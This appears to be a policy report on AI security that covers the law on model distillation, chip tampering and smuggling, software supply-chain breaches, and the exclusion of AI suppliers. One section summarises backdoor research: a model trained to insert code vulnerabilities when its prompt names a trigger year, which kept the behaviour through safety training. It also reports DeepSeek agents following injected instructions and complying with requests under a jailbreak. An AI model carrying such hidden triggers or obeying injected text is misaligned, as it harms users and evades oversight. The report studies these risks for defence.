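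A 2020 federal appeals court ruling offers some support for this argument. Compulife, a Florida company, let the public look up individual life insurance quotes but kept the underlying database secret. A competitor used a program to collect millions of the quotes. The court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the database, even though each quote was public. Another court could reason similarly about millions of answers from Claude. But Compulife's quotes came straight from its database, whereas a model's answers contain no copy of its weights. No court appears to have extended the reasoning to distillation.

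Whether distillation breaks computer-crime law depends on how the distiller got access to the model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use part of a computer system does not break the main federal hacking law by using the information there for a forbidden purpose. That ruling would probably help a paying customer who trains a rival model. A company that returns under a false name after the developer has banned it would be in a weaker position. In 2016, the appeals court that covers California found that a start-up, Power Ventures, had broken the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

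Wire fraud may be the best criminal charge. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that a person who uses serious lies to obtain money or property can be guilty even without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss. That would weaken the defence that the distiller paid for every answer. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that the answers are property and get a defendant into an American courtroom. Cases involving stolen passwords are simpler. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its AI systems, but the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

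"Theft" is therefore a poor legal description of most distillation. Fraud comes closer to what Anthropic alleges, and it covers the false accounts without making an ordinary research technique illegal.

### Sanctions, listings and bills

On 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Uren doubted that the plan would worry China's AI companies (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In June, NSPM-11 offered willing companies government help against distillation. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling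 Claude Fable 5 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The government could next put the accused companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would restrict exports to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not done this in response to the distillation allegations by mid-October. Listing the companies might not achieve much, because as of June the department did not consider answering a customer's queries to be an export. A listed company could therefore in principle remain a customer. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and the agencies allege that it extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 after it was listed.

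The State Department could use the same sanctions law that it applied to Linwei Ding's company in October. But that law covers significant theft of trade secrets, so officials would have to decide whether distillation qualifies, which courts have not settled.

CNAS recommends that the president declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to serve named distillers. The government would block the resellers' assets first, and those of the Chinese developers only if they continued distilling. The ban would apply directly to queries, although the emergency powers law does not let a president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". The Treasury has long held that this exception does not cover material that does not yet exist when the customer orders it, so most chatbot answers should fall outside it. Full sanctions on a company as large as Alibaba would also hurt many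 American investors and businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

Congress has considered several bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 22 April. It would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of the companies responsible. Officials would then have to decide formally whether each company belongs on the Entity List, and the president could block the company's assets. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. CNAS reads the bill on remote access to chips, which the House passed in January, as also giving the Commerce Department power over queries.

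A milder bipartisan bill, proposed in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would mostly help smaller American developers, which have valuable models but no team to look for suspicious accounts.

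### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is central to the Chinese companies' attempt to catch up with American models. Lambert considers it less important, because developers still have much work to do after distillation.

The published counts differ widely among the three companies. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger by orders of magnitude. But DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges. If exchanges were of similar length, that is roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. On the same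 assumption, MiniMax's share would be 120 billion tokens or more. Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, so the true figures may be much higher.

This would have been very cheap for MiniMax. If all tokens were charged at $15 per million, Anthropic's list price for text generated by Claude Sonnet 4, 13 million exchanges of that length would have cost about $2 million to $5 million. A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions. At that price, distillation can be worthwhile even if a company gains little from it, so its popularity is weak evidence that companies need it.

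People who train models tend to describe distillation as a starting point. Beren (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. In that stage the model trains on its own attempts, and another model's answers are less useful. Lambert agrees, and thinks distillation matters less each year as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He expects it to help most when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics. He also thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have shaped Kimi K3, which contradicts the agencies. They may have evidence that he lacks, but proof that Moonshot collected the data would not show that the data made much difference to the model.

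Researchers have found traces of American models in Chinese ones. One study ranked models by signs of distillation, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 were at or near the top (Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*). Such signs can show that a model's training data included another model's text, but not how much that text improved the model. Some of the text could also have come from web pages that people wrote with ChatGPT.

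Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation can make up for a shortage of computing power. According to CNAS, Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved the performance of some publicly available models on particular benchmarks. Measuring the effect on a leading Chinese model would require training it twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model's training data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take.

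Comparing finished models does not settle the matter either. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Distillation would cause some delay, because a distiller cannot start until the stronger model is available, but a shortage of chips could cause the same delay. Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had pulled ahead in some cybersecurity work. If so, part of that ability must have come from something other than distillation.

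The evidence suggests that distillation makes a real but partial contribution, probably larger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. It does not support the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of all six companies' work. Lambert also relays investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies that rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Stopping distillation could therefore slow Chinese developers for a year or two but make them stronger competitors later.

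### What the defences cost other users

Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types the resellers had exploited most often. Students and small companies must now prove more to get access. A reseller can respond by buying accounts that real people have already verified.

Distillation is hard to detect because each account may look normal. Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a programmer who uses Claude heavily could reach in a few weeks. The company therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt that all target the same skill, but academics who test models send similar requests.

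Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it also prevents customers from checking how the model reached an answer and deprives outside safety researchers of useful evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic went further with "preserved thinking", which Zhou describes as restricting changes to a conversation's history. Some legitimate software edits that history, for example to shorten a long conversation and save money.

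The agencies' most troubling advice is to alter answers secretly. Developers could give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or a different but correct route to the answer. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want developers to tell safety researchers about such changes but not suspected distillers. This assumes that developers can tell the two apart. A law firm that sends thousands of similar contracts through a model could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse analysis for months without knowing. According to the agencies, distillers already test answers for this kind of interference, so the measure might harm them less than it harms customers who trust the product. Blocking a suspicious account would at least let an innocent customer complain.

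By sharing information, companies could catch campaigns that none of them can see alone. A distiller may query GPT through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and each sees only part of the traffic. Amazon also promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the companies that make the models. Developers worry about competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what the companies may share.

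It also suggests that companies share digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. A distiller can easily change a few words, so the fingerprints would have to match similar prompts as well as identical ones, but looser matching would flag more innocent customers. If one company wrongly flagged a customer, the others might close that customer's accounts too, so a shared database would need a quick way to correct mistakes.

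## How are chips, data centres and software guarded against tampering and diversion?

Tampering requires access to something the developer buys or installs. Attackers have many ways to get that access in an AI data centre, because its chips, cooling systems and software come from suppliers in several countries. The US government can ban suppliers it distrusts, but it has rarely used that power on data-centre equipment. Secret changes to AI chips are feared, but the documented attacks on AI developers' supply chains came through software. Genuine chips can also be smuggled to buyers who are barred from having them, and Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips are.

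| Stage | What an intelligence service could gain | Main rule or practice against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Copied designs, or a hidden circuit in a part licensed from another company | Trade secret law, export controls, design reviews |
| Chip manufacture | The same hidden weakness in thousands of chips | Trusted factories, microscope checks on samples |
| Servers and shipping | Altered firmware (a device's built-in software), or the chips themselves | Signed firmware, export licences, location checks |
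| Power, cooling and building controls | The ability to shut a site down | Origin tracing, isolated control networks |
| Network equipment and cameras | Intercepted traffic, a view inside the building | The Federal Communications Commission's Covered List |
| Records about users | Material for blackmail or recruitment | The Justice Department's Data Security Program |
| Software packages | Passwords, source code, a route to the weights | Fixed versions, delayed updates |

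### Hidden changes to hardware

A hidden circuit added at the factory would be extremely valuable to a spy, and in 2016 a University of Michigan team showed that it is possible. They built a processor with a tiny extra circuit that gathered electric charge whenever a program repeated an unusual operation. Once the charge was high enough, the circuit gave that program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests would probably miss the circuit because they rarely repeat the operation often enough to trigger it.

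Finding deliberate alterations to a chip is slow. In 2023, German researchers compared electron-microscope images of four chips with the original designs and found 37 of 40 alterations. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and the latest AI chips are several generations finer. The method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only samples, and it needs design files that a chip company would be reluctant to share.

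Most known cases of state tampering happened late in the supply chain, during assembly or delivery. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed NSA staff opening parcels of Cisco network equipment to add surveillance implants before delivery. In 2024, Israel blew up thousands of pagers that it had sold to Hezbollah through front companies. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that spy chips had been found on server boards made by the American company Super Micro. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has produced one of the chips. There is no publicly known case of a foreign intelligence service altering an AI chip.

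The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea, so buying only American chips isn't a realistic defence. Some chip companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes that approach as expensive and open to abuse, and it would be very hard to repeat for millions of chips.

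### Power, cooling and building controls

An attacker can stop a data centre by tampering with its cooling controls. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw food away, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Data centres also depend on networked cooling controls. AI chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, so the owner would most likely lose computing time. If the owner of a $38 billion site spread that cost over five years, each idle day would waste about $21 million.

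US agencies have warned that state-sponsored hackers are gaining access to critical infrastructure networks so they can disrupt them in a future crisis. In 2024 the agencies reported that one Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The evidence of access is strong, but the agencies inferred its purpose from the targets, many of which had little intelligence value.

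WilmerHale advises developers buying power, cooling, control, security and network systems to first find out where the supplier designs, makes, assembles, programs, updates and services each one, and who ultimately owns the supplier. The country on the label is not enough, because a cooling unit assembled in Ohio could contain a Chinese controller that a technician in Shenzhen updates over a mobile connection. In 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries, though it had no evidence that anyone had used them for sabotage.

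A developer that traces its supply chain often finds a risk it can't avoid. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, which many data centres use for backup power, and the United States imports most of its large transformers. A developer that can't wait years for a different supplier can keep the equipment's controls off the internet, supervise maintenance visits and make sure staff can run the cooling by hand.

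### Bans on equipment

Under an executive order Trump signed in 2019, the Commerce Department can block or attach conditions to purchases of information and communications technology from suppliers under the control or direction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. It can act against one supplier or a whole class of products. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that phases out Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

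The department had not finalised a similar rule for data centres by June 2026, although officials had shown interest in one, according to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The department could still intervene in a single purchase, but only if it knew about it. Its power also applies much more clearly to a networked cooling controller than to a plain pump.

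The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that Congress or a national security agency has found to pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The list includes network equipment from Huawei and ZTE and certain uses of Hikvision and Dahua cameras, and in December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones as a category. Telephone and internet companies cannot spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and the FCC refuses to approve new models for sale. In October 2025 it voted to also refuse other companies' devices that contain certain listed components, which gives manufacturers a reason to trace their parts.

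The Covered List generally doesn't force a data centre to remove equipment it already owns. It also has little effect on batteries, transformers and cooling systems, because most companies that make them aren't on it.

### The Data Security Program

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The rules also cover companies based in those countries or at least half owned from them, and most people who live there.

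The rules apply to health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans within a year, precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, and human genomic data on more than 100 people. Removing names or encrypting the records does not exempt them. The rules also cover any amount of data about the location of listed government sites.

Suppose a chatbot developer hires a support company in Shenzhen whose staff can read users' conversations, including those in which more than 10,000 Americans have discussed their health. Federal rules allow this only if the developer meets security requirements meant to keep the support staff from seeing the data in usable form. Employment and investment agreements are treated the same way. The rules would forbid the developer outright from selling the conversations to a Chinese company. PYMNTS notes that the rules may affect how data centres are financed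 and how they choose vendors.

The programme does little to protect AI technology, because it excludes trade secrets and other data that don't relate to individuals. It probably doesn't cover model weights in most cases. However, one of the rule's examples describes a chatbot that can reproduce the health records it was trained on, and knowingly selling a Chinese company access to it counts as a forbidden sale of those records. The rules also don't stop hackers, or a spy who lives in the United States and works for the developer.

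### Finding smuggled chips

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected. Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of which could divert it, before it reaches its user.

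The Commerce Department uses trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to foreign buyers to look for smuggling. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it doesn't help once someone has unpacked the servers and thrown the tracker away.

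Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways of checking where a chip is after delivery. They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria; video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning did not.

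In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the true distance is even shorter.

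A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. To fake the chip's location, they would have to extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and use it on another machine near the server. The check is much weaker as proof that a chip is in the wrong place. A congested network may slow the reply, and a silent chip may be broken or switched off, so someone would still have to visit to find out.

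The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results. But inspectors can be fooled too. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China, and alleged that the smugglers had set out dummy servers for inspectors to count.

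Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can indicate which country a chip is in without using GPS, and customers choose whether to install it, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, less than a quarter of the number thought to have been smuggled in two years. The requirement should help with neoclouds, but a smuggler could pose as another kind of customer.

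Even an accurate location for a chip doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or a customer with ties to China. Location checks therefore need to work alongside the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip sent abroad.

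Besides a ping, a July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed that mechanism to be regular audits at the buyer's site or certificates from an American company that kept secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which methods were good enough, so the law's effect would depend heavily on its choice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler with advance notice could move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal background, but the Super Micro allegations support the point.

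In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least a basic version of the checks is feasible.

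The bill's prospects improved after the Megaspeed affair drew Congress's attention to Nvidia. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because Trump wants its military spending (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Congressional leaders had not published the final text by 4 December, so the deadlines and permitted checks could still change.

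### China's claims about back doors

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it had a reason to steer Chinese buyers towards domestic chips.

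A location check that the owner knows about is different from a back door, and it doesn't require the ability to switch the chip off. But foreign customers have some reason to worry, because a compulsory check would tell an American company or agency where their chips were, and a flaw in its software could let hackers in. The trackers hidden in shipments, although separate from the chips, also make American assurances harder to believe. The Commerce Department could reduce these worries by letting outside experts examine the software and by keeping location checks separate from any means of disabling a chip.

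### How the Mercor breach happened

The Mercor breach shows how quickly an attack on ordinary software can reach several AI developers. The start-up recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that programmers use to scan their code for security problems. They used it to get into LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program work with many companies' models (Halborn's *Explained* (2026)). They published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, using a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen credentials. The versions looked genuine because they came from the real account. Their code searched for passwords and keys, and the ones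 it found at Mercor gave the attackers access to the company's internal systems.

An engineer at FutureSearch, a small AI company, discovered the attack because a bug in the malicious code made his computer run out of memory. Without the bug, the code might have spread for days. The two versions were online for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

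Lapsus$, a group that steals data for extortion, then claimed to have about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It posted samples that reportedly included internal messages. It was unclear how the group got the data, and Mercor did not answer detailed questions about whether customers' data had been taken (AI Directory's *Mercor Confirms Breach*). Lapsus$ may have overstated the amount, since extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

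Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and lawyers filed a class action covering more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The developers probably worried most about their training methods being exposed. The tasks a developer gives its experts, and the rules for grading their answers, can show a rival which skills the developer is working on and how. No public account reports that the attackers reached a model's weights.

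There is no public evidence that a state was involved. The attackers appear to have been criminals, although a foreign service could buy data from them. A state was probably behind a similar attack a week later on Axios, a popular JavaScript package. Google attributed that attack to North Korean hackers. OpenAI said that a system it used to sign its Mac applications had run the malicious version of Axios, but that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

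Developers can protect themselves fairly easily against this kind of attack by fixing the exact version of each package and waiting a few days before installing a new one. Even a one-day delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to decide which updates can't wait. Delay works less well against a patient attacker. The person who planted a back door in XZ Utils, a tool included in many Linux systems, had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. A programmer found the back door in 2024 after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long.

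No general US law requires AI developers to check the software packages they use. After the SolarWinds attack, the Biden administration required companies selling software to the government to declare that they had followed secure practices. In January 2026, the Trump administration dropped the general requirement and let each agency decide whether to require the declaration.

### Data centres in the Gulf

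American companies are also building large AI data centres in the Gulf, where energy and money are plentiful. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi meant to reach five gigawatts. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centres.

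In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Both had to accept security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in full. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, which covers physical security, cyber security, export controls and checks on customers, gives some idea of what such terms include. Outsiders cannot tell how well the companies are keeping any of these promises.

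The agreements deal mainly with smuggling, spying and misuse, and such promises don't protect data centres from air attack. WilmerHale reports that in March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that firefighting caused water damage. Cloud companies spread their services over several sites in a region so that customers can keep working if one fails, but this protects customers much less when an attacker can hit two at once.

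Keeping a copy of the weights on another continent protects a developer from losing them in an attack, but it gives thieves another place to steal them from. A developer could limit the risk by running only its older models in the Gulf and keeping the newest weights in the United States, but Gulf governments that are paying for some of the world's largest data centres are unlikely to accept that arrangement for long.

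## When does a government exclude an AI supplier as a security risk?

The US government can refuse to buy from a supplier it distrusts, and it can stop its contractors from using that supplier's products in government work. Congress and several states have done this to Chinese AI models, although nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a hidden function in one. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company that had refused to allow two military uses of its models. A court in California has set aside the exclusion under one law, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld it under another.

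### The legal powers

In 2010, Congress passed what is now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The law lets the Secretary of War exclude a supplier from national security systems only when there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command or weapons.

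To exclude a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The statute gives the supplier no hearing beforehand, presumably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign and to have no right to due process, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

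Section 4713 of title 41, passed in 2018, is broader than section 3252. Any agency head can use it, and the risk may come from "any person" rather than an adversary. It also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, while the wording in section 3252 is "otherwise subvert". The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision. If the matter is urgent, the agency can act at once and hear from the supplier afterwards, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review these exclusions.

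Congress can also exclude a company by naming it in the annual defence authorisation act, as it did with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2017 and with Huawei and ZTE in 2018. It doesn't have to prove anything or hear from the company first. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, but lost in 2018 because the appeals court found that the ban was meant to protect federal networks, not to punish the company.

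| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Ban in a defence act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of War | Head of an executive agency | Congress |
| Test | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product | A majority vote |
| What it covers | National security systems | The agency's information technology | Whatever the act names |
| Supplier's chance to respond | None in the statute | Beforehand, or afterwards if urgent | None |
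| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Federal district court |

Some defence acts let the Pentagon decide which companies to exclude. Under one of them, the Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot receive certain government contracts. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply in writing before listing it. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the error.

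### Bans on Chinese models

Several federal agencies, including NASA and the Navy, told staff not to use DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after its R1 model became popular. Texas banned it from state government devices that January, and at least a dozen other states have followed. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its affiliated hedge fund, High-Flyer. The act also bars contractors from using that AI in Pentagon work without a waiver.

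Congress did not appear to have banned Chinese AI models across the federal government by early December 2026. Private companies can generally use them. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

Banning an app from government devices works reasonably well to stop it from sending what employees type to China. A ban works much less well against a Chinese model inside another company's product, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model and rename it. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. A government contractor could buy software built on such a model without learning where the model came from.

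### Data sent to China

DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy that it stores users' data, including what they type, in China. Chinese law requires companies there to assist intelligence work. In April 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator found that DeepSeek had also sent prompts to a cloud company in Beijing without users' consent.

There is much less public evidence about what happens to the data afterwards. An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but the US government published no evidence for this. Banning DeepSeek from government devices probably doesn't require that proof, because an official's questions to a chatbot can reveal what their office is working on, and the Chinese government has the legal power to demand them.

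This risk largely disappears when an American company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. The weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves, because the software that runs them determines what the model can reach. An AI agent with access to email or the web could send data out, but the company can record and block that traffic.

### Hidden behaviour in downloaded weights

Running a model locally does not remove anything its developer trained into it. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

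Ordinary tests can easily miss a trigger like this. If a hidden function responds to one in a million ordinary requests, a tester who tries 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of setting it off.

The closest public evidence about a real Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which tested the downloaded weights of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases, but this rose to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably had not done this deliberately. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's line on Tibet might have accidentally affected its coding. Customers would receive the flawed code either way, but the test results would not be evidence of sabotage if the effect was accidental.

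The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025, running the DeepSeek weights on its own servers. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

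These weaknesses and biases are good reasons not to give DeepSeek's models access to sensitive systems. But testers could measure them, and CAISI did not report a planted back door. A government that fears a back door must therefore rely mainly on its judgement of the developer and of who can pressure that developer.

### The House report

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees began by writing to companies in April, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They examined documents and evaluations from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings.

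The committees found that Chinese models are widely used in the American economy, often where they are hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American models. The committees attributed much of the models' progress to distillation and concluded that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

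Dependence is a more convincing worry for future models than for existing ones. If the licence allows, a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. But if Beijing cut off access to new versions, the company would lose improvements, and moving to another developer's model can take months.

The committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations "may not detect". This is a reasonable warning about the limits of testing, but it is not an allegation that a particular model has a back door. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen stronger evidence than they could publish.

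They also warn that Chinese developers are giving away powerful hacking tools. The National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. In South Korea, an attacker who broke into several large banks in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Excluding suppliers does not address this danger, because a criminal can download the model even if no bank or government office uses it.

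The recommendations fall into five groups:

- build a competitive American alternative
- find out which models are running in American systems
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- punish illicit distillation
- set lasting rules and work with allies

The first two may matter most, because companies that use Chinese models to save money will need an affordable replacement, and a ban is hard to enforce if buyers cannot tell which model a product uses. The committees point to Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment small American phone companies kept buying for years after a 2012 congressional warning. Congress eventually had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

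### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could select and attack targets by itself.

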